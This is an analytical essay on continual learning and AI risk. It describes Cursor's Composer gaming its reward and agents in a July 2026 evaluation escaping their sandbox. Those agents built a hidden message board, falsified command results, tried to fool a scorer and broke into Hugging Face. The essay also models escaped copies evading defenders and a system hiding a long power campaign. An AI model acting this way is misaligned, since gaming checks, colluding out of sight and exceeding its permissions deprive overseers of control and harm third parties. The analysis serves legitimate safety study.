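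Quality control may be the hardest problem. A company that now tests one model before each release would have to test a different one for every user. If a million users each got an update every night and each check took one minute on one processor, the checks would occupy nearly 700 processors around the clock. A one-minute check would also miss many faults, since forgetting can damage rare abilities while leaving common ones intact. With adapters, a provider could go back to an earlier version when a user complained. But if the fault had developed over several weeks, going back far enough to remove it would also remove everything useful the model had learned since.

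## Retraining on deployment data across many copies

A company that gives each user a private set of weights has to test every set. To avoid this, it can train one new model on records of everyone's sessions and replace the old model everywhere. No copy learns anything lasting while it runs, but each copy of the new model starts with what was learned from all the sessions.

Suppose a copy working for an online shop finds that a popular payments library sends a refund twice if the connection drops, and spends an hour fixing the problem. The scaffold records the session and signs of how well it went, such as whether the programmer kept the new code. Software then removes passwords and customers' names, discards sessions that have nothing to teach, and grades the rest. The developer trains the next version on the best ones, tests it and releases it. Copies of the new version working for other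 shops are more likely to avoid the double refund, although none of them has come across it before.

### Cursor's updates every few hours

The company behind the code editor Cursor has described this process in the most detail. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day and explains how Cursor trains it on the responses. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a chance p of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is

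0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

Cursor's reinforcement learning method needs data from the model it is training, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can train the next. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted roughly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion.

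In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) described a similar method that Cursor uses to retrain Composer, a coding agent. In a cycle of about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens from user sessions, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs tests to check that the new version isn't worse, and deploys it. In comparisons run on live users, Composer 1.5's edits lasted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses took 10.3% less time.

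Those gains are modest, and an interview in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* helps explain why. In simulated training, a model can try the same task 16 or 128 times, and the developer can compare the attempts. A real user asks only once, so each session gives a much noisier signal, and a failed experiment annoys a customer. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, calls learning from live users "pretty inefficient". He adds that it can't produce a good model from scratch, because people won't use a bad one long enough to train it. Composer 2 started from an open model, Kimi 2.5, and was trained extensively on code and simulated tasks before it learned from live users.

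### Learning from corrections

From a rejected suggestion, the model's developer can learn that something was wrong but not what would have been right. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gets the right answer from the code that programmers eventually write. When Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy makes a suggestion, the system records the text on either side of the cursor. Once the programmer moves on to something else, it saves whatever is now between those two pieces of text. A second language model trims the result to a single step. Further checks remove faulty code, passwords and malicious patterns, and the system reduces the share of trivial completions and of odd edits such as large pasted blocks.

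Over five months, the share of suggestions that developers at Tencent Cloud accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Dong and colleagues also tested the model on users outside the company, who accepted 37.55% of its suggestions, compared with 25.01% for a model without this training. These users benefited even though they had supplied none of the training data, which is good evidence that a population of copies can learn in this way.

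The CodeBuddy results are weaker evidence that a model keeps improving as people use it. The monthly gains came while engineers were improving data collection and filtering, and the main training used a fixed set of 50,000 examples. In a separate test on Python code, performance improved unevenly as the training set grew from 30,000 to 200,000 examples. CodeBuddy receives about 2.7 million requests a day, so 50,000 examples are equivalent to less than 2% of a day's requests.

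A user's next message often shows what was wrong with a model's reply, though the conversation doesn't supply a corrected answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses self-distillation to learn from these messages, training a model towards the reply it would have given if it had already seen the user's complaint. Training on real conversations from the WildChat collection made the model better at following instructions without harming its other abilities. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also reports improvements from training on a fixed set of user conversations. It predicts much larger improvements from a deployed model that keeps updating, but its experiments don't test this.

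### When the grades are wrong

Any such system depends on telling good sessions from bad ones. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied what happens when this grading goes wrong over many rounds. Small models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters attempted 30 tasks a day, mostly on a simulated shopping site, and each night Kongsilp trained an adapter on the attempts a judge had accepted. Kongsilp ran this experiment 127 times, each for two weeks to a year of simulated time.

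Models that judged their own work improved at first and then got worse. Kongsilp also built a separate model to grade attempts from the user's reaction alone. An early version counted polite thanks as success, and three of its five runs collapsed. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to the results of training on the true outcomes, but by day 60 they had fallen to the level of the self-judging models, apparently because so few lessons passed the stricter test. Across 97 two-week runs, a higher share of failures among the accepted lessons tended to go with a worse final result (rank correlation −0.81).

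Pooling records from many users would help with the shortage of lessons, but it wouldn't correct bias in the feedback used to judge them. If customers usually thank an assistant for trying, even when it fails, feedback from a million customers will be as misleading as feedback from one. In a customer-service test where simulated customers couldn't see whether the assistant had really changed their booking or account, 80% of the accepted lessons were failures that a customer had thanked the assistant for. The test used tiny models and simulated customers, so the exact figure may not carry over to large models.

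Cursor had a related problem, known as reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing what its developers want. Cursor originally discarded sessions in which Composer sent an invalid command to a tool. Composer learned to send broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded session carried no penalty. Cursor then started counting these commands as failures. Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed this later through monitoring and changed the reward.

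They argue that real users are harder to cheat than a benchmark, because users are trying to get something done. That is plausible for code that either runs or doesn't, but less so for legal or business advice that may take a year to prove wrong. Training on users' immediate reactions to such advice would mainly teach the model to sound convincing.

### The experience of 30,000 agents

The amount of experience available is enormous. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's busiest internal platform had about 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at any given moment in August 2026. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives the figure as over 30,000. If 30,000 agents run all day, they produce

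30,000 × 24 = 720,000 agent-hours.

At 2,000 working hours a year, the agents' 720,000 hours per day equal 360 working years. If only 1% of those hours contained a usable lesson, the agents would still collect 7,200 hours of useful experience per day, or 3.6 working years.

The 1% is an assumption chosen only to show the scale. An hour of an agent's time also isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's, since the agent may write far faster or spend most of the hour waiting for a test to finish. The calculation shows how much experience Anthropic could draw on, but it doesn't show that Anthropic trains on these records.

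Repeated experience also adds little. Suppose there are 1,000 lessons to learn, all equally common, and each useful hour contains one at random. After n hours, the agents can expect to have met a share of

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)ⁿ

of them. That is 63% after the first 1,000 hours and more than 99.9% after 7,200, so the second day would add almost nothing. In reality some lessons are much rarer than others and would keep turning up for longer. Patel expects the same pattern in consulting. The first thousand agents would each learn a lot and the next thousand less, and he doubts that the millionth would see anything important that all the others had missed.

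A large population does have an advantage with rare events. A full-time worker would take five years, on average, to encounter a fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours, whereas 30,000 agents running around the clock would encounter it about 72 times a day. With that many cases, a developer could also compare different ways of handling the fault.

### What the shared model misses

Most of this experience takes a long time to reach users, if it reaches them at all. Jain says that most other providers release a new model only every few months. Cursor shows that the cycle can be much faster, but Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Feedback comes later when agents work alone for longer, and Cassano expects to have to lengthen the cycle again. If a strategy takes six months to succeed or fail, a model can't be trained on the result any sooner.

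Privacy rules and contracts exclude other records from training. Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the company can train on new or resumed chats and coding sessions from its free, Pro and Max plans if the user allows it. It keeps this data for up to five years, compared with 30 days for users who refuse. Anthropic presents this as giving users a choice. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) points out that users previously had to opt in and now have to opt out.

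The terms don't apply to business, government or education services, or to access through Anthropic's API. These exclusions probably cover a lot of the long, specialised work that would be most useful for training. But a developer can train on records from its own internal agents without asking a customer.

Even with full access to the data, a shared model would be bad at learning what is particular to one employer. Patel describes a dinner where a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that they could easily train a model to do that. Patel argues that the training would have to cover how her particular lab prepares slides, and then someone would have to repeat it for the next lab and the next small task. Pooling the data makes this harder, since filters like Tencent's are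 designed to reduce the influence of unusual edits.

Different employers may also want conflicting things. If 60% of projects use pnpm and 40% use npm, no single default is right for all of them. But training on many projects can teach a model to check which one a project uses before installing anything. A shared model can become better at finding out local facts even though it can't store them all. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. These could retain more local knowledge, but each would need its own training and testing.

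### Repeated mid-training and continual learning

An online essay, *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, argues that this kind of retraining is no substitute for continual learning. (Mid-training is an extra round of training on selected material after the main training on text.) Its example is a monthly Claude release trained on successful Claude Code sessions. According to the essay, this might produce very powerful coding agents, but they couldn't fully automate jobs. The retraining would improve the model's "world model", its general knowledge of how things work. It wouldn't give the model a lasting "world state", its grasp of what is currently happening in a particular job, which exists only in the key-value cache, whereas people develop both throughout their lives.

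The distinction is useful, but the claim about the cache is too strong. A note that the refund service is half converted is also a record of the current state, and the agent can read it next week. The natural reply to the essay is that frequent releases could improve an agent's general skill while its notes preserve local facts. After six months in a job, an agent might have received six upgrades and built up a folder of notes that each new version can read.

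Training can also make a model better at using such records. Cassano says Composer practised compaction during its simulated training. Composer's context window holds 200,000 tokens, but Cursor trained it on sessions that ran to millions of tokens.

No published result tests this combination over months in one job, so it is still only a plausible answer. It seems least able to supply knowledge that is both local and hard to put into words, such as a feel for one lab's slides or one client's taste. Notes can't fully convey such knowledge, and a shared model will tend to average it away. The sceptic's second premise, that the workarounds don't make up for frozen weights, is therefore fairly strong for this kind of knowledge, but it is weak for skills that thousands of people use and can quickly check the results of, including much of programming.

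Patel describes a suggestion from the researcher Beren Millidge that would cover both kinds. Specialised agents would learn in their own jobs, and a central "hive mind" model would periodically absorb what they learned. But this would require agents that can already learn on the job, which is the ability in dispute.

### Control over the loop

The developer runs every step of this process, which limits the danger. A copy that someone steals, or that escapes onto other computers, stops receiving updates and can learn this way only if it or its new owner sets up another training system. The developer can also examine each new version before release and hold it back if it has become better at something dangerous.

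The value of that chance depends on the release schedule and on what the tests can detect. A release every five hours would produce about 1,750 versions a year. If outside evaluators needed two weeks to test one version, it would be 67 versions out of date when they finished. The tests that Jackson and colleagues describe are meant to detect a version that has become worse, so one that had become better at breaking into computers could easily pass them.

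People also cannot read all the training records beforehand. Mint reports that one monitoring system at Anthropic flags roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further automated review, and that only about 50 of these go to a human. That system looks for misbehaviour and doesn't select training data, but human review of a similar number of training records would also have to be very selective.

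Agents that share a model also fail together. Suppose 100 agents learn separately, and each has an independent 1% chance of picking up a habit of deleting backups in some unusual situation. On average, one of them will have the habit. If all 100 run the same model, there is a 99% chance that none has it and a 1% chance that all do. The average number of faulty agents is the same, but an organisation that could cope with one faulty agent might not survive 100 at once. Once the developer has found the fault, though, a single release can remove it from every copy it still controls.

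## Which dangers require learning on the job

A developer's control over retraining limits a dangerous system only if the system has to keep learning. The argument from frozen weights depends on that need, which varies from one danger to another. Changing someone's mind in a conversation may take ten minutes, while winning control of a country may take years. For each danger, it helps to ask how long it takes to carry out, how much the system has to learn that training couldn't supply, whether it can rely on notes or a human for memory, and what the evidence shows.

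| Threat | Duration | What training can't supply | Possible memory | Evidence so far | Effect of not learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help to human attackers | Minutes to months | Details of the attacker's own situation | The human | Models help non-experts with lab work | Hardly matters |
| Autonomous cyberattack | Hours to days | The target's layout and flaws | Context, notes, shared files | Frozen models took over test networks and parts of a real company's systems | Hardly matters |
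| Survival outside a developer's control | Months or longer | New defences and changes in software | Notes copied with the model | Very little | Slows it |
| Automated AI research | Months to years | Judgement about which ideas will work | Notes, colleagues, retraining | Strong engineering, weak independent research | Slows it, and may block full automation |
| Persuasion | Minutes to months | The other person's views | The conversation and saved notes | One conversation can have lasting effects | Hardly matters |
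| Long campaign for power | Years | How opponents are changing | Notes, but only in part | No direct test | Probably blocks it for a frozen system acting alone |

### Help to human attackers

A person who uses a model to prepare an attack can keep track of earlier results themselves. If an experiment fails on Monday, they can describe the failure to a new session on Tuesday. A human directs the work, so this isn't dangerous autonomy, but the harm could be just as severe, and the model's lack of memory does little to prevent it.

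The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has reported this kind of help in biology and chemistry. According to a December 2025 press release from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models beat PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts do lab work they couldn't have managed before. This headline finding is about lab work in general and doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon.

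Lab work depends on tacit skill, such as knowing what a healthy cell culture looks like, and a sceptic could argue that a model which has never practised can't pass this on. But the attacker at the bench is the one who needs the skill, and people can learn it through practice. A model that doesn't learn from its users can still tutor the attacker, though one that learned from thousands of users' failed experiments might be a better tutor.

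In cyber operations, too, a human can keep the records, choose the targets and notice when a defender becomes suspicious. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, but gives no details of how much the AI contributed.

### Attacks on simulated networks

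An attacker that works alone has to find out how a particular network is arranged, which it usually can't learn in training. AISI tests this ability with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours to complete it.

The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish this range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview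 also completed a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts.

If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model with a 30% chance of finishing would get each step right 96.3% of the time (0.963³² ≈ 0.30). Raising that to 98.4% would double its chance of finishing to 60%, so a small gain in reliability can matter a lot. An attacker can also try again. Over three independent attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 30% to 66%, or from 60% to 94%, even if the model learns nothing between attempts. Retrying works only if a failed attempt doesn't alert the target.

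In the spring, these networks were arguably too easy a test because they had no active defenders or security tools, and a model was not penalised for setting off an alarm. AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. It simulates a company doing sensitive research, with three separate groups of machines, automated protection software and no deliberately planted route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

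GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra's. The Jakarta Post reports just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, possibly for its fastest run. Designing, building and securing the range had taken five months.

These attacks did involve learning. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined findings from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. So the sceptic is right that a serious attack can require a system to learn on the spot, but the models could do this within a run, with their weights unchanged. GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol because better training before its release made it better at finding things out during the attack.

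The sceptic can still fairly reply that nobody was defending Zero Energy while the models attacked it. AISI had also turned off one kind of Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. A team that changed its defences during the attack would force the attacker to learn again, but the team would have to notice the attack first, and 15 hours leaves little time for both.

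### The attack on Hugging Face

A real attack in July 2026 was a harder test of the premise. Agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gave an outside account the same day, based on about 1,300 agent transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR. Greenblatt, whose reply to Patel concerned simpler tasks, works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

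The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them at once, some with budgets large enough to run for days, and had switched off safeguards that would have hidden the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

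Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from that group. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed it could create folders in a store of software packages that all the agents used. Other agents could read the folder names, so it used one to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. When one agent found them, its reasoning began, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

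Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the right answer to any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would search their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they spent the following days trying to get past that check. OpenAI had no such check, and submitting the answer would have earned full marks.

The agents targeted Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find records showing how the scorer worked. On 10 July, an agent found login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. Early the next morning, it found a way to read private files on Hugging Face's servers. That afternoon, about 65 hours after the main board began, another agent ran its own commands on them. Roughly 700 agents joined the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least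 four hours.

In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running commands in one place to having administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Many recognised that this was outside their task, and some raised ethical objections. One agent vetoed another agent's plan to email a dataset's owner from a hacked account, and the other agent complied. More often the reasoning ended like this: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A handful of agents considered alerting a human, but the investigators found none that did.

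Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all the main coordinators the investigators had identified. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later. OpenAI didn't connect the intrusion with its own agents until 20 July. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer.

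### The message board as shared memory

The board did serve as a memory. About ten hours after it began, a new agent was given the same task as the board's founder, with a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the new agent's reasoning shows that it skipped a piece of code because the founder had already inspected it. It then organised hundreds of agents to explore different ways of deceiving the scorer. The new agent could work from instructions alone, unlike the students in Patel's saxophone lesson, because it already had the skills and needed only the facts.

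The board also preserved knowledge that individual agents lost. Each agent worked in a container, an isolated environment that sometimes reset and returned the agent to an earlier state. Messages on the board survived these resets, so agents began saving copies of their notes there. They also shared working tools as well as facts. One agent found a way to falsify the recorded results of its own commands and posted the code, which others tested and improved. About 7% of the transcripts contained results that agents had falsified this way, all in small tests.

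Agents also found a way to pass on information about what happened after their own runs ended. Normally an agent can't find out how the scorer treats its answer, because the agent stops running when it submits. Some agents left behind small programs that posted a message when the scorer started. One of these messages revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer, which helped later agents target their own programs more precisely. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time, partly because some agents were willing to risk failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

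But the board had the usual weaknesses of written memory, on a larger scale. Its main listing became so long that agents created separate mailboxes. Agents sometimes undid one another's work, and at least one impersonated another by accident. Some confidently predicted when the next wave of resets would come and were wrong. The mistaken belief about the scorer persisted through tens of thousands of messages, much as agents in Continual Learning Bench held on to early mistakes. Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. They also warn that GPT-5.6 Sol, which they relied on heavily to analyse the transcripts, may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was.

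The clearest evidence of lasting memory comes from after the attack. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the shared store, and used them to regain administrator access to it. Nobody had trained the new model on the first agents' discoveries. It could use their work because they had left it in a form that another capable model could read and run.

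### What training had already taught the agents

Some of the agents' earlier message-sharing took place during training, when rewards do change the weights. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note in the shared store asking others to upload it. More notes followed. OpenAI's later review found that agents had occasionally learned to use improvised channels like this one, and that training had reinforced the habit. Over one of the training runs behind the internal research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious forms, such as sharing prohibited data, became much more common. Agents also tried more often to probe the surrounding computer systems, and some of those attempts had earned rewards.

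The July attack took place in evaluation runs, which measure a model without training it. The agents therefore discovered Hugging Face's weaknesses, passed them on and exploited them without weight updates from those discoveries. Weight updates from earlier training had made agents more inclined to look for hidden channels and cooperate through them. On 6 July, OpenAI erased the agents' existing messages by replacing the shared store, but within three days agents had set up another message board. OpenAI thinks the earlier training probably made this idea more obvious to them. Nobody has independently checked OpenAI's account of the training, because the company limited the outside investigation to the weeks around the attack and excluded the question of how the behaviour arose.

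The attack therefore did depend on learning in the weights, but that learning came from training, which every frozen model has been through, and was over before the agents started their tasks. A sceptic could more reasonably object that the agents didn't get what they wanted, even with hundreds of copies, several days and a target that didn't lock them out until the end. The harm also fell well short of a catastrophe. But the argument from frozen weights works only if the lack of durable learning prevents this sort of attack, and a shared text store was enough to sustain one for several days. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot".

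### Survival outside a developer's control

An escaped system would need a copy of its weights, computers to run on and a way to keep both. The agents in the July attack gained access to outside machines and storage, but they still depended on OpenAI's computers to run the models, so OpenAI could shut the models down and restrict access to their weights. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that by December 2025 AISI had seen early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments, and had seen no harmful or spontaneous behaviour in the models it tested. The July attack shows that harmful behaviour can arise without anyone asking for it, but not that a model can keep itself running independently.

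Learning matters more here because survival has no natural end. Passwords expire, providers close accounts and defenders get better at finding copies. Suppose defenders remove a share d of the copies each month, and each remaining copy starts b new ones on average. The population is then multiplied each month by

(1 − d)(1 + b).

If d is 20% and b is 0.5, the population grows by 20% a month (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2). If defenders learn to recognise the copies' habits and d rises to 40%, the population shrinks by 10% a month (0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9). Copies with frozen weights could still read about the new defences, change their tactics and share notes. That might be enough if each change is easy to describe. They would have trouble if survival required a way of working that none of them had learned in training.

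The lack of learning probably slows the threat from escaped copies without ruling it out. The sceptic's most convincing point is that copies of one model share weaknesses, so a defender who found one could use it against all of them. But an escaped copy would have its own weights to experiment on, and with enough computing power it could try to retrain itself. Copies that did nothing conspicuous might also face few defenders for a long time.

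### Automated AI research

AI research could be dangerous even if the systems doing it never left the laboratory, because it could produce more capable systems faster than people learn to control them. By Anthropic's index, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index doesn't measure time directly, but if that 26% had taken up the same share of researchers' time and now took none, the programme would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74), and the rest of the work would still depend on people.

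In an independent test, good engineering by AI agents didn't guarantee good research, which suggests that people still contribute more than engineering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a general rule, and newer models may do better.

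The missing part may be what researchers call taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth months of work. People develop it by making predictions, seeing them fail and gradually changing how they think. Byrnes says a fixed network can't learn this way. The sceptic's reply is strongest here, because agents as a group have already accumulated far more hours of research than any scientist has, yet they haven't become reliable independent researchers. Notes mostly just saved time for the agents that Qin and colleagues tested.

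The rejected papers don't show that a lack of learning caused the failure, though, since the models might just need better judgement from their original training. A company can also supply memory in other ways, because its staff remember past projects and it can train the next model on records of the last one's work. Frozen weights therefore slow automated research and may prevent a system from doing all of it alone, but a company can still hand over more and more of it. The automated research could also produce better methods of continual learning, which would help remove this limitation.

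### Persuasion

A conversation is short, and the other person tells the model most of what it needs to know about them. In the 2024 study *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had about 2,200 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about conspiracy theories they believed. After three rounds, their belief had fallen by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as strong two months later. The model didn't need to remember anything in the meantime, because the lasting change was in the people. The experiment used true information to correct false beliefs, so it doesn't settle how well a model could do the reverse.

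Manipulating someone over several months would take more memory. An assistant could save notes on the person's friends, worries and past decisions and read them before each conversation. It might miss a change of mood that a close friend would sense, but most of what it needed could fit in a file.

A mass campaign can also run many trials quickly, which Patel's litigator cannot. At 100,000 conversations a day, a chatbot would take about 46 minutes to run the roughly 3,200 trials needed to detect a five-point improvement. Ordinary software could record which message worked better, without any change to the model's weights.

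The lack of continual learning therefore hardly matters for persuasion itself. However, experiments recruit people who have agreed to talk, whereas a real campaign has to hold people's attention while rivals reply and audiences grow suspicious. This is a fair objection to claims about winning elections, and it matters more the longer a campaign lasts.

### A long campaign for power

Continual learning seems most necessary for a campaign to gain lasting control over a government or a large part of the economy, which could take years. The system would have to work out which allies would keep their promises, which officials had become suspicious and what its opponents would do next. It could record some of this in notes, but much of it is judgement about particular people, and it may see the result of a decision only once, many months later. Opponents would also study the system, as Bouchard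 says AlphaStar's opponents did.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system has a 5% chance of being exposed each week. Its chance of staying hidden for a year is only about 7% (0.95⁵²). If it learns from its close calls and halves the weekly risk every 13 weeks, that chance rises to about 29%. If its opponents learn instead and the weekly risk doubles every 13 weeks, the chance falls to roughly 1 in 100,000. Learning therefore matters much more in a contest that lasts a year than in an attack that takes a weekend, when there is little time for either side to learn.

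No experiment has tested anything like such a campaign, and the indirect evidence mostly favours the sceptic. In Continual Learning Bench, for example, one model did worse at poker with its notepad than without it. When Hugging Face revoked the agents' access in July, one of the remaining agents concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait. This was only one agent, and the main coordinators had already stopped running, but a human intruder would probably have suspected that a defender had intervened.

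A frozen system acting alone would therefore probably fail at a long campaign against alert opponents. The sceptic can add that the worst outcomes people fear from AI, in which humans permanently lose control, seem to require such a campaign. On that view, a model that can break into a network in 15 hours is a serious security problem but can't take over.

That reply depends on the system acting alone and on the campaign lasting long enough for its opponents to adapt. A political faction or a company could use frozen models for most of the work and supply the memory and judgement itself. A developer could also keep retraining the model on records of its work without realising what the model was trying to achieve, though the model's aim would have to survive the retraining. A system might also avoid a long contest by acting quickly. In July, OpenAI got the alert that led it to its own agents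 a week after the first commands ran on Hugging Face's servers.

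## How learning after release affects safety

According to the argument from frozen weights, a system's inability to learn limits what it can do. Frozen weights are also a safeguard, because the model people use is the same one a safety team tested before release. Learning after release would weaken this safeguard even if it added little to the system's abilities.

### Why fixed weights help testers

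Fazl Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate and deploy. Evaluators test a model and write a report, which stays valid until the developer releases a new version. When a test produces no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is, by a standard rule, about 3 divided by the number of tries. If a model refuses all of 3,000 dangerous requests, the evaluators can be 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than one in 1,000 requests of that kind. That figure still holds six months later if the weights stay fixed, but if they change every night, it applies only to the first day's model.

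Fixed weights also preserve the developer's last corrections. Developers usually wait until late in training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and nothing overwrites that training after release. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an online essay, calls this the last-mover advantage. It also helps developers who leave dangerous material out of the training data. A frozen model can still read some of that material in its context window, but a system that learned permanently could study it for months. A malicious user could also feed such a system the material one piece at a time, which is harder for a filter to catch than a whole training set.

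Fixed weights were never a complete safeguard. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had fixed weights, and even if an agent's weights are fixed, once it keeps notes, its context includes material that no tester has seen.

### A coding assistant after six months

Barez imagines the first six months after the release of CodeBot, a coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default.

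In the first month, CodeBot learns new libraries and each team's conventions, and the release test results are still largely accurate. By the third month, security researchers have spent many hours discussing real vulnerabilities with it. CodeBot has become better at exploiting them, although nobody intended this, so the report's finding that it had limited ability to do so is out of date.

By the fourth month, CodeBot has also learned from users who object when it refuses. Suppose 10,000 people a month object, and 98% of them have a legitimate reason. Training on user satisfaction will teach CodeBot to give in, which also helps the 200 who don't have one. If the release test was a single request for malware, CodeBot might still refuse and pass, because the training has changed only what it does after a user objects.

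Barez adds that CodeBot might learn to recognise safety tests and behave more cautiously during them. This is the least convincing part of the story, because he doesn't explain what in ordinary coding work would teach it to do that. The danger is greater if evaluators test CodeBot while it is learning, since the tests then become part of its training. They can avoid this by testing a copy with learning switched off.

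Catastrophic forgetting could also erase CodeBot's safety training, because no set of weights is reserved for refusals. CodeBot's daily work may contain few requests it should refuse, so the damage could go unnoticed for a long time.

Cursor also updates Composer often, but it tests each version before users get it, a step that CodeBot lacks. Updating often is therefore less of a problem than releasing updates before anyone has checked them.

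### Bounded, readable and shared updates

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* classifies updates in three ways. An update is bounded if there is a limit to how far it can move the system from the version that evaluators tested. It is readable if people can see what the system learned. It may also affect one copy of the system or many.

| What changes | How far it can take the system | Can people read it? | Who is affected |
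|---|---|---|---|
| A notes file on one computer | Limited by what the fixed model does with text | Yes | One user |
| An adapter trained nightly for one customer | Further, depending on its size and training | Not directly | One customer |
| A shared memory of stored activations | Depends on how the model uses it | Not easily | Every copy that reads it |
| All the weights, trained continuously on everyone's work | No clear limit | Not directly | Everyone |

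According to the essay, the risks are much more severe when updates are both unbounded and opaque, and sharing adds to them. That seems right, but limiting an update's size doesn't limit its effect on behaviour. The edit that GPT-6 Astra made to improve a small model's mathematics changed only about 0.016% of its weights. A single line in a notes file can matter just as much if it is an instruction to trust the wrong person. Someone can find and delete that line, however, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove one harmful pattern from a network's weights.

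According to the essay, AI companies are somewhat unlikely to publicly release systems whose updates are unbounded and opaque. But it predicts that open-source versions will appear once continual learning is widespread, and if those were much more capable, companies would face pressure to follow. Companies might also keep such systems for internal research, where outsiders would have less chance to examine them.

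### Jobs that reward the wrong behaviour

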